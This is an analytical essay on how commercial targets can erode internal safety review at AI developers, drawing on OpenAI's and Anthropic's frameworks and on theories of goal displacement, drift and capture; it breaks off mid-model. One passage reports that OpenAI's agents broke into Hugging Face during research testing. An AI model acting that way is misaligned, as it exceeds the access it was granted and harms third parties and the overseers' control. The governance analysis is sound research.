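# Commercial Targets and Internal Safety Review at AI Developers

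## What internal safety review is, and how it can fail

Internal safety review is how an artificial intelligence (AI) developer decides whether one of its own models is safe enough to train further, use inside the company, or release. A person, team or committee inside the company, here called a safety review body, studies test results and proposed safeguards and gives an opinion. The launch or training run should not go ahead until someone then records an approval, called the sign-off. Many large developers publish their rules in a safety framework, which states which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides.

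The same companies also sell their models. They set launch dates, revenue and usage goals, and limits on computing cost, and expect particular units to meet them. Such commercial targets are ordinary business practice, but they may change the outcome of the review. A process meant to find out whether a model is dangerous could then become a formality before a launch that managers have already decided on.

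### From test results to sign-off

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets out these steps for its models in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers three capabilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI reserves the process for "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and handles lesser harms elsewhere. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to meet Californian and European law, includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

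Suppose OpenAI has trained a new model and wants to sell it. Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, because a determined attacker would try to get round refusals. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or an outside evaluation. The SAG has discretion over whether to ask for this slower work, and a member who knows the planned launch date also knows whether the work would delay it.

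If the model has reached the "High" level, at which it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, staff write a Safeguards Report. It describes how the harm could come about, which protections are meant to prevent it, how well they performed, and how much risk remains. Cost limits matter at this stage because many protections use computing power that the company could otherwise sell or use for research. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. A product team with a fixed budget per query could rule out a safeguard with that overhead before any reviewer has compared it with a cheaper, weaker one.

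The SAG then recommends the launch, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes others. OpenAI wants these requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risk, so the reviewers' instructions already include some regard for the schedule. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, accepts the remaining risk and makes the final go or no-go decision. Revenue goals affect this step most directly, since a chief executive is responsible for the company's growth as well as its risks. OpenAI also commits, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail.

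During 2026 OpenAI began to describe reviews at earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safety review as a condition for moving a model from research to internal use, and from there to customers, and acknowledges that such requirements slow releases. The rules for training are less settled. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this. The matter had become practical because Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, as announced in *Path to Astra*. At that level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it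 has specified adequate safeguards.

### The review bodies and their powers

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the SAG and its chair to one-year terms, which it can renew. The SAG reports to the same leadership and cannot block a launch. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster". The framework does not identify the members, as the newsletter Obsolete pointed out in April 2025. A spokesperson said at the time that Sandhini Agarwal, a long-serving employee, was the chair.

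The staff who prepare the evidence have their own reporting line. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety department under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development and launch decisions. Earlier involvement is an advantage because a reviewer who arrives in the last week can change very little. The merger also makes one executive responsible for both research and safety.

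The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, sits above management. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the SSC can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the SSC can review decisions and require reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework leaves open whether the full board could lift a delay imposed by the SSC. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the SSC when OpenAI created it in May 2024 but had left by that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* reported that OpenAI added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and former employee, to the SSC in September 2026. The board of OpenAI Ireland also has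 oversight for European purposes.

The SSC therefore has considerably more formal power than the SAG and is further removed from the people it oversees. Its weakness is that it learns about a model largely from reports that management prepares. Because it meets at intervals, it also cannot easily notice when nobody has run a test.

OpenAI also used to share a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest partner. The board, set up in 2021 with representatives from both companies, had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain level of capability. In principle this was a stronger control than the SAG, because approval required the agreement of people OpenAI did not employ, but Microsoft had its own products waiting for the same models.

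Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the central role in safety review to one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had adequate safeguards, then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before deployment. The trustees are outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose their own successors. They have the right to elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. They don't approve models, so they influence any single launch indirectly, through their power to change who sits on the board.

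The officer's discretion is clearest in the rules on internal use. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of past safety targets, includes a commitment to audit the behaviour of certain powerful internal models. The officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use before the audit is finished, provided that staff complete it and seek a second approval within a reasonable period. Anthropic promised to examine these decisions in its published Risk Reports, and it retired the whole goal in October 2026.

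The other large developers described their arrangements more briefly in the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind referred decisions on dangerous capabilities to corporate councils, including its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Meta relied on a central review led by senior decision-makers. Neither framework set out how the company picks these people or who may overrule them. At Microsoft, the executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, based their decisions on a written recommendation, which had to show, among other things, that the benefits of a release outweighed the remaining risk.

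Corporate governance offers a standard for assessing these bodies. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that many companies, especially in finance, divide risk management into three "lines". The first line makes the product and is primarily responsible for its risks. The second supports and challenges the first. The third, internal audit, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. The SAG resembles a second line because it advises the executives who appoint it. Schuett argues that frontier developers also need the third line, but concedes that senior management can capture an internal audit team too.

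### Displacement, capture, drift and the ordinary trade-off

Commercial targets might distort a review through goal displacement, capture or drift. Goal displacement happens when an organisation pursues a means, a measure or a rival goal in place of its stated purpose. It can happen without bad intentions. For example, a review team whose managers count completed reviews may come to treat completion as the job. Capture happens when a reviewer's decisions shift towards the interest of those under review and away from the interest that the review exists to protect. Money, friendship, career prospects or dependence on the product team for information can all cause it. Drift happens when reviewers gradually loosen their standards for approval, through steps that each look small. Even honest and independent reviewers can drift if they have grown used to a risk that has not yet caused harm.

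None of these is the same as accepting some risk for a benefit, which a reviewer must do to approve anything. OpenAI's standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe risk, which leaves room for judgement about how much is enough.

In a hypothetical example, two companies, Alder and Birch, each plan to release an AI assistant for hospital pharmacists on 1 June. In January, both set the same approval threshold, which is the highest risk at which a reviewer still approves a release. No more than 5 of 1,000 expert attempts to extract dangerous laboratory advice may succeed.

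Alder's testers succeed 4 times. The reviewers note that an extra filter would reduce this to 2, but would also block many legitimate questions about toxic drugs. They approve the launch without the filter, write down their reasons and set a date to revisit the decision. Birch's testers succeed 8 times, ten days before the launch. The head of product, who also decides the reviewers' bonuses, asks whether answers with a missing step should really count. The reviewers remove three such answers, which lowers the count to 5, and approve the launch.

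Alder has made a trade-off, whereas Birch has chosen its definition of failure to fit the launch date. Birch may be right that incomplete answers are harmless, and the final figures, 4 and 5, look much alike to an outsider. One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine that both launches had been planned for September, with the same models, users and risks. Alder's reviewers would have reached the same decision, but Birch's would probably have kept the original counting rule and asked for better safeguards. Reviewers may properly weigh the harm that delay can do to the pharmacists and their patients, but not a missed sales target, which hurts only the company.

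Birch's story can contain all three distortions. If the reviewers mainly wanted to finish on time, the schedule has displaced their purpose. If they gave way because of their bonuses, the head of product has captured them. Drift begins with the next model, when the reviewers treat the new counting rule as normal and accept a score of 6 because the last product caused no trouble.

The law sometimes limits which benefits a decision-maker may count. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions when they allowed OpenAI to restructure, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company. The group considers the most important concession to be a requirement that directors of the new corporation consider only OpenAI's mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, when making safety and security decisions. Under that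 duty, directors could still weigh a model's benefits to its users, but they could not count revenue for its own sake.

### Five ways a review can fail

The simplest failure is that the company skips the review. This can happen without open defiance, because somebody has to decide whether a launch falls under the rules. OpenAI's framework applies to a deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover, and the SAG settles ambiguous cases. A product team that describes its model as a minor update may never reach the SAG. Work that precedes a launch can also escape review. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California's lawsuit over the incident concerns research testing, not a product release. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other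 Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A company can also shorten the review, which biases it towards approval even if everyone involved is careful. Testers discover what a model can do by trying different prompts, tools and settings, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Testers who stop early are therefore more likely to miss a dangerous capability than to report one the model doesn't have.

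An executive may overrule the reviewers. OpenAI's rules allow this, and an executive can have good grounds for it, such as evidence the reviewers lacked. Overruling becomes a failure when the grounds are commercial, but outsiders will struggle to tell when they are. OpenAI documents the decisions and reasoning of its Safety Advisory Group, and employees can request a summary of the group's recommendations. The company also commits to publishing its reasons for major deployments, but its list of public disclosures does not include the group's recommendation. Reviewers who expect to be overruled may also soften their advice beforehand, which leaves no record of a disagreement.

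Managers can instead leave the reviewers in place and give them easier criteria. OpenAI's framework openly allows the company to lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do this only if the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully increase, it publicly acknowledges the change, and it remains more protective than the other developer. The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less when the same capability is available elsewhere. But OpenAI would judge whether these conditions are met while under competitive pressure itself.

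Finally, a company can divide the review among teams so that no one is responsible for all of it. One team tests capabilities, another builds safeguards, and a third writes the report. Each can do its part well while no one checks whether the combined work is adequate. OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that it had spread preparedness work over several teams and had brought all governance together under the SAG. A former employee told the newsletter, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". That is one person's recollection, and specialisation has obvious merits when the risks range from viruses to software exploits. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar dispute in August 2026 over a report that OpenAI had disbanded its central Preparedness team, which the company denies. OpenAI responded that the research leaders for each type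 of risk all report to the head of safety, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

### Data that would reveal drift

A single witness or document can establish that a developer skipped or overruled a review, because that is one event. Drift is harder to prove because every step has a plausible reason. It shows up only in records that cover many reviews, and the pattern in each kind of record could also have an innocent explanation.

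| Data | Pattern that would suggest drift | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate at equal risk | Reviewers approve a growing share of models with the same remaining risk | Staff now estimate risk more precisely and need less margin for error |
| Review time | Reviewers spend fewer days on models that are just as novel | Automated tests have replaced manual work, or older safeguards still apply |
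| Exemptions | More models go into use before the review ends, and the later check takes longer to arrive | The company simply launches more models |
| Changed criteria | Most changes loosen the rules, and many come shortly before a launch | New research has shown that the old criterion measured the wrong thing |
| Harm after approval | Approved models cause more incidents for the same amount of use | Better monitoring finds incidents that staff used to miss |

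The approval rate is the most direct of these measures, but it works only if reviewers score risk consistently over time. If they gradually give the same danger lower scores, the approval rate at each score will stay flat while their real standard falls. A company could check for this by removing the dates and names from old files and asking its current reviewers to decide them again. If they approve models that earlier reviewers refused on the same evidence, the standard has fallen.

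Harm after approval is the measure that matters most to the public, but it is slow to show changes in rare risks. If each approved model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, ten approvals in a row will pass without one about 90 per cent of the time (0.99 to the tenth power). If standards slip and the chance triples to 3 per cent, ten approvals will still pass without a disaster about 74 per cent of the time. A company could therefore relax its review considerably and see no sign of it in its accident record for years.

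Developers publish almost none of this. OpenAI commits to releasing test results and its reasons for major deployments, with redactions where it sees a need, and to publishing material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* with a justification within 30 days. Neither of its two frameworks commits it to publishing approval rates, review times or a count of exemptions. Anthropic partly discloses changed criteria in its archive of goals, which shows that it moved the first phase of a project on extreme security from May to September 2026 to put the resources into a broader security goal. Anthropic also discloses that it no longer routinely checks a sample of its training data against the published principles for Claude, because the check had found nothing that its other reviews missed. These reasons may well be sound, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of them.

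Outside assessors with access to internal records could collect the missing figures. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work as "embedded assessors". Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations appear to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to employees beyond a pre-approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

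## Theory: how measured targets displace the purpose of a review

Developers publish so little about their reviews that outsiders have to begin with theory. Sociologists and economists have long studied how organisations lose sight of their purpose. Their work suggests which parts of a safety review would weaken first under commercial targets, and what might protect those parts.

### Early studies of goal displacement

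In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels examined the German Social Democratic Party, which had set out to transform society. To do that, it needed members, funds and full-time officials. The officials grew cautious because a confrontation with the state would have endangered their salaries and positions, and preserving the party gradually replaced transforming society as the goal. The reference entry *goals-displacement* credits Michels with the first account of this process and adds that the new goals often serve the interests of employees.

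The same displacement can happen in charities. The blog Martins Library (2013) summarises S. D. Clark's study of the Salvation Army in Canada, whose leaders devoted more and more attention to maintaining the organisation as it grew. They gave up evangelical work in places where local donations could not support a branch. Similarly, if members of an AI developer's safety team expect managers to dissolve the team after an unpopular refusal, they may approve a doubtful launch so that the team can do good later.

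In a 1940 essay, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton argued that bureaucracies train their staff to follow procedures because procedures make work reliable, and that staff come to value the procedures for their own sake. They then follow the procedures even when doing so defeats their purpose. A reviewer with this habit would check that every part of a safeguards report is complete without asking whether the safeguards would stop an attacker. This can happen even at a company with no commercial targets.

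Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority compromised its aims to win support. Congress created the agency to develop a poor region of the United States. The agency worked through established farming institutions, which gained influence over its agricultural programme and shifted it towards better-off farmers and away from conservation. Reviewers who rely on product teams for access and information could make similar concessions, and displacement would then begin to overlap with capture.

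An organization's original purpose tends to be displaced when nobody can readily observe progress towards it, as Warner and Havens (1968) argued in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*. Managers struggle to tell whether staff are advancing such a goal, so they turn to something they can count. Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, note that public agencies are often judged by counts of inspections or solved criminal cases because these are easier to measure than what an agency contributes to society. Safety review is an extreme case because it succeeds when disasters do not happen. Nobody can point to the accident that a longer review would have prevented, even though everyone in the company can see whether a product came out on 1 June.

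The management scholar Steven Kerr added the effect of rewards in a 1975 article. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but customers complained only about underpayments and kept overpayments. It also tracked the share of claims that staff paid within two days, which left little time to ask a surgeon what had been done. New employees soon learned an informal rule to pay when in doubt.

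A product team will protest at once if safety reviewers delay a harmless model, but a wrongly approved model may cause no complaint for months, or ever. Kerr's list of common follies includes companies that hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects, and companies that hope to hear bad news early but reward people for agreeing with the boss.

Kerr's most direct example of paid reviewers comes from Broward County, Florida, where court-appointed experts judged whether elderly or disabled people were still competent to manage their affairs. Psychiatrists earned $325 if they found a person incapacitated and $125 if they did not. In 1993, 570 of 598 completed cases, or 95 per cent, ended in a finding of incapacity. Kerr clearly blames the fees, but he gives no figures from a county that paid the same fee for either finding, and families may have brought mostly well-founded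 cases.

Targets can also lead people to falsify performance figures. University of Kansas' *Study sheds light on how, why middle managers can coerce employees* (2017) describes a company where senior managers were so intent on one unit's figures that middle managers made their staff produce the "right" ones by deceptive means. Many employees raised ethical concerns, but most went along. Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, faulted the senior managers for never checking whether the work behind the figures had been done. *Goal setting as a motivator of unethical behavior*, by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, reports a laboratory experiment in which unmet goals encouraged misconduct even without money at stake, most of all among people who had only just missed them. The reviewers at the hypothetical company Birch had also narrowly missed their target, with three failures more than their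 limit.

### Two tasks and one bonus

These accounts do not explain when a reward does more harm than good. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked this out for employees whose jobs have several parts.

A reviewer at Birch might divide the week between closing reviews and probing models for unknown dangers. Managers can count closed reviews, but they can't easily measure the probing, because a week without a discovery may mean either that the model is safe or that the reviewer barely looked.

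1. Both tasks draw on the same attention. If the reviewer spends *c* hours on closing and *q* hours on probing, the personal cost of the work depends only on the total, *c* + *q*.
2. The reviewer enjoys the job enough to work 40 hours without any bonus. Beyond that, each further hour is more tiring. Suppose that the 41st hour has a personal cost of $10, the 42nd of $20, and so on.
3. On a flat salary, the reviewer works 40 hours and does not mind how to divide them. Managers can ask for 20 hours of each task and get them.
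4. Managers now add a bonus worth $50 for each hour spent on closing. An hour of probing is just as tiring and earns nothing extra, so the reviewer moves all 40 hours to closing and adds five more, stopping when the next hour would cost more than $50.

The company has gained 25 hours of closing and lost all 20 hours of probing. If a review without probing is worthless, the bonus has made the job worthless.

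Under what economists now call the equal-compensation principle, an employee will divide attention between two equally tiring tasks only if the next hour earns the same on each. When managers cannot measure one task, they cannot pay a bonus for it, so the bonus on the other must also be zero if the employee is to do both. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that flat pay is then the best contract, even for an employee who does not mind an uncertain income. A penalty for closing reviews would not help either, because the reviewer would then close none.

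A launch date can have the same effect as the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that contracts for commercial buildings often reward builders for finishing on time, while contracts for home remodelling seldom do, even though delays in remodelling are common and very disruptive. Their explanation is that commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, whereas a homeowner who pays for speed may get careless work. They concede that another plausible reason is that homeowners often change the design halfway through. If their first explanation is right, a deadline is safest where someone can check the quality of the finished work, which is difficult with a safety review.

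Some evidence from business fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on fast-food chains, where franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentives. The managers looked after an asset they did not own and whose value was hard to measure, so a strong sales bonus could have led them to neglect it. This shows only that the contracts are consistent with the theory, and none of the research concerned people whose job is to refuse approval.

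The all-or-nothing result also depends on the assumption that attention moves freely between the tasks. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus rate on closing is proportional to

*B*c − *B*q × (*C*cq / *C*qq).

Here *B*c and *B*q are what the company gains from a little more closing and a little more probing. *C*cq is how much more tiring further work on one task becomes as the reviewer does more of the other, and *C*qq is how quickly probing becomes more tiring as the reviewer does more of it. If the tasks compete, *C*cq is positive and the best bonus shrinks, sometimes below zero. If one makes the other easier, *C*cq is negative and a larger bonus is justified. For example, a reviewer who runs many automated tests may learn where to probe by hand. A reward for running the tests would then improve both parts of the review, so a company can't assume every measured target is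 harmful.

Managers can also change how jobs are divided instead of changing pay. In a model with two employees, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a company should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to the other, with weak ones. This supports keeping safety reviewers apart from staff who have launch targets. Such separation does not help within the review itself, because a company cannot make one employee responsible for a review's speed and another for its thoroughness. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates how freely a company can divide up work.

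A reviewer on a flat salary also has a financial incentive to approve products if promotion depends on launches. An executive who holds past delays against reviewers when deciding promotions is in effect rewarding approval, even if no contract includes a bonus for it.

### The price of a delay

The multitask model concerns how hard reviewers look for danger. Commercial targets can also change what reviewers do once they have a risk estimate, and a short calculation shows how.

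Suppose a reviewer believes a model has a probability *p* of causing serious harm after launch. If it does, the reviewer will suffer a loss *L*, which might include dismissal, a lawsuit and guilt. If the reviewer delays the launch, they will suffer a loss *D*, which might be a smaller bonus or the anger of the head of product. A reviewer who thinks only of these losses approves the launch when *p* × *L* is less than *D*, which means when *p* is below *D* / *L*.

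If *L* is 100 and the risks of submitted models are spread evenly between 0 and 10 per cent, a reviewer who loses 2 from a delay has a threshold of 2 per cent and approves a fifth of the submissions. If the company then announces the launch date to its customers, the reviewer's loss from a delay might rise to 5. The threshold would then be 5 per cent, and the reviewer would approve half of the submissions.

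| Cost of delay to the reviewer | Approval threshold | Models approved per 100 submitted | Average risk of an approved model | Expected harmful launches per 100 submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 5% | 50 | 2.5% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10% | 100 | 5% | 5 |

Between the first two rows, approvals rise by a factor of 2.5, but expected harm rises by a factor of 6.25, which is 2.5 squared. A higher threshold lets through more models, and the additional models are riskier than those the reviewer approved before. The 30 models between the two thresholds have an average risk of 3.5 per cent and account for 1.05 of the 1.25 expected harmful launches.

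Harm rises with the square of the threshold when risks are spread evenly across submissions. If most submissions carry almost no risk, a higher threshold lets through few additional models and adds little harm. If many submissions have risks just above the old threshold, harm rises faster than the square. This could easily happen where product teams stop improving their safeguards as soon as they expect to pass.

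The reviewer's decision depends only on the ratio of *D* to *L*, so a smaller personal loss has the same effect as a more expensive delay. A reviewer who expects to leave the company before any harm appears, or who shares the blame with a large committee, will accept more risk even if nobody applies pressure. Neither number includes the loss to the public, which could be thousands of times larger.

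Scoring risks too low has the same effect as raising the threshold. If reviewers record half the true risk of every model, a written limit of 2 per cent allows models with a true risk of up to 4 per cent, and expected harmful launches rise from 0.2 to 0.8 per 100 submissions.

### Drift towards an unseen limit

Few reviewers consciously weigh a lawsuit against a bonus, but Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains how an organisation can reach the same result without that calculation. Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at a Danish research laboratory, drew the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three limits: the points beyond which the company fails financially, the work is more than its staff will bear, and the staff lose control of the hazard, so that an accident can follow.

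Managers push their staff away from financial failure, and the staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move daily practice towards the third limit. People constantly vary how they work to cope with problems such as a missing colleague or a late delivery. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. The variations that save time or money tend to last, unless they lead to visible trouble.

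Dangerous systems have several layers of protection, so when one layer weakens, the others often prevent an accident and the problem goes unnoticed. Suppose an AI developer relies on testing, filters and monitoring, each run by a different team, and each independently misses 10 per cent of dangerous cases. One case in 1,000 gets past all three. If each team then saves some effort and misses 20 per cent, 8 cases in 1,000 get through. The company's error rate has risen eightfold although each team's has only doubled, and no team could work that out from its own figures.

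Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. People in separate departments had made decisions about the ship's equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking procedure. They were trying to keep costs down in their own part of the business and could not see how their decisions combined. An ordinary variation in one person's behaviour was then enough to cause the disaster. Rasmussen argues that if an extra precaution had prevented that act, another act would very likely have set off the accident later.

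This kind of drift can also multiply the harm from a loosening threshold. If Birch's reviewers start with a limit of 2 per cent and raise it by a tenth of its current value at each of ten launches, it ends at about 5.2 per cent. Each increase looks small, but with the even spread of risks, expected harm ends up nearly seven times as high as at the start.

Broken rules are a poor guide to drift. Rasmussen observes that people almost never follow instructions to the letter, because the writers could not foresee every situation. Civil servants can even go on strike by following all their rules. After an accident, an investigator will therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule, often by doing what everybody did. This complicates Merton's worry about excessive obedience. A reviewer who departs from the testing plan may be cutting corners or may have noticed something the plan left out,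 and only the reviewer's reasons distinguish the two.

Rasmussen's evidence comes largely from disasters such as those at Bhopal and Chernobyl. Organisations that drifted and then corrected themselves do not appear in accident reports, so these cases can't show how often drift ends badly. The model also does not specify how fast organisations drift or how to calculate where the limit lies.

Rasmussen's remedies follow from this mechanism. A wider safety margin may achieve little, since people adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns counter the pressure for efficiency only while they last. He puts most hope in making the limit visible to the people who work near it and letting them practise handling it.

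Visible limits are harder to set for an AI model than for a ship. Engineers can calculate the load at which a ferry becomes unstable, but they have no comparable way to calculate when a model becomes too dangerous to release. Developers use substitutes instead, such as the limit of 5 successful attacks in 1,000 that Alder and Birch set. These visible limits are also measured targets, and Kerr warns that simple, quantifiable standards tend to cause goal displacement outside highly predictable work. Birch met its limit by changing what counted as an attack. A developer that follows Rasmussen's advice would therefore need someone other than the product team to control the counting rules.

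### What can hold a threshold in place

None of these theories implies that failure is inevitable. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model assumes that employees care enough about their work to do a certain amount without a bonus, and flat pay is the best contract only because of that. If reviewers did only work that earned a bonus, a flat salary would buy no review. Kerr likewise accepts that some employees do their jobs well without formal rewards, though he calls their employer "only a fortunate bystander". A company that relies on conscience alone cannot produce more of it when a deadline approaches.

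In the approval example, conscience and liability both raise *L*, the reviewer's expected loss. When the cost of delay rises from 2 to 5, the threshold stays at 2 per cent if *L* rises from 100 to 250. The extra 150 could come from a law that holds reviewers personally responsible, the prospect of losing a professional licence, or concern for the people who might be hurt. Liability is probably the least dependable of these if harm is slow to appear or hard to trace to one approval, because the reviewer will then discount it.

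Professional norms can also stop a reviewer from making this calculation at all. An engineer who will never sign for a test that nobody ran does not weigh the consequences of delay, so a higher *D* has no effect, at least until the pressure breaks the norm or the company finds another engineer. Norms can change gradually, though, because new reviewers learn from their colleagues what is acceptable.

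Strengthening these forces also has a drawback. Kerr describes doctors who may wrongly tell an ill patient that nothing is the matter, or a healthy one that they are ill. The first mistake can bring a malpractice suit and deep embarrassment, while the second is safer for the doctor and may bring in more income. Doctors therefore lean towards diagnosing illness, and healthy patients undergo needless treatment. A reviewer with a great deal to lose from a harmful launch and nothing to lose from a needless refusal would similarly lean towards refusing launches.

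This example shows what the public can lose through excessive caution. It keeps the same spread of risks but counts only effects on the public. Each launch brings users a benefit of 3, and each harmful launch causes the public a harm of 100.

| Approval threshold | Benefit to users per 100 submitted | Expected loss to the public | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 2% | 60 | 20 | 40 |
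| 3% | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| 5% | 150 | 125 | 25 |

The best threshold is 3 per cent, where the expected harm of the riskiest approved model equals its benefit. A limit of 1 per cent leaves the public no better off than one of 5 per cent. Rasmussen also gives a practical reason to be cautious about strictness. People under pressure may erode an excessive margin unpredictably, so working close to a known limit can be safer.

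Conflicting rewards may be deliberate. In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) reply to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewards that look foolish can help them do so. On this view, an AI developer might sensibly reward its product teams for launches as long as its reviewers have enough independence and power to resist those teams. The argument fails if the same launch targets also determine the reviewers' careers, because then nobody in the company is rewarded for defending safety.

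The right strictness for a review also depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. If a harmful launch does 10,000 units of harm to the public instead of 100, and the benefit to users is still 3 units, the best threshold falls from 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent. At risks that small, years without an accident would give a reviewer almost no evidence about whether the threshold was right.

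## Theory: how reviewers come to serve those they review

A company can set the right threshold and still get the wrong decisions if its reviewers favour the people they review. Economists and lawyers call this problem regulatory capture and have studied it mainly in public agencies. Their theories need some adjustment when reviewers work for the company they review.

### From public regulators to company reviewers

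George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually "acquires" its regulation and that agencies run it mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry has much to gain from a favourable rule and will offer politicians votes and money in return. The cost is spread across millions of consumers, each of whom loses too little to make it worth learning about the rule or fighting it. One of Stigler's examples is the American Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Another is lorry weight limits in the early 1930s. Railways were losing short-haul traffic to lorries, and Stigler found that states where railways made shorter hauls tended to set stricter limits.

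Some of his evidence was weaker. When Stigler tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. An anniversary essay on the website ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. The now familiar label "regulatory capture" came from others. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

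The same imbalance of interests exists at an AI developer. A product group gains a great deal from one approval, while the people who bear the risk are scattered and mostly unaware of the review. Stigler's remedy also applies. He thought it pointless to preach to commissioners who favoured the railways, and proposed changing the commission's political support and rewarding its members on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers.

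An AI developer's internal safety reviewers are its employees, unlike the commissioners who regulate a railway. A railway that secretly paid a commissioner would be bribing an official, but an AI developer openly pays its reviewers, promotes them and can dissolve their team. It also writes the safety framework they apply, whereas a commissioner applies a statute that no railway can amend. Payment by the company can't be the test of capture, because every internal reviewer would fail it. Reviewers' independence has to come from the company's structure, especially from who sets their pay, who can remove them and who reads their findings.

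The company also has a reason to want honest reviewers, because it would bear part of the cost of a disaster through lawsuits and lost customers. A single product group may gain from a launch that damages the company as a whole, so the board has a reason to protect the reviewer from that group.

### The board, the reviewer and the product group

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986), the economist Jean Tirole analysed organisations with three levels. A principal wants a job done well, an agent does it, and a supervisor reports to the principal on the agent. Tirole's central point is that the supervisor and the agent may form a coalition against the principal, which can greatly reduce both the effort that goes into supervision and the information that reaches the principal.

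At an AI developer, the board can be the principal, the safety reviewer the supervisor and the product group the agent. A simplified version of the model works as follows.

1. The board decides how to pay the reviewer, including any reward for reporting a danger.
2. The reviewer tests the model and sometimes finds solid evidence that it is dangerous. The reviewer can hide this evidence but cannot invent it.
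3. If the reviewer hides a bad finding, the launch goes ahead and the product group gains *G* = 10 in bonuses and promotions.
4. The group can offer the reviewer favours, such as praise to senior managers, extra computing time or a future job on the product team. Favours are a clumsy form of payment, so each unit that the group spends is worth only *k* = 0.3 to the reviewer.
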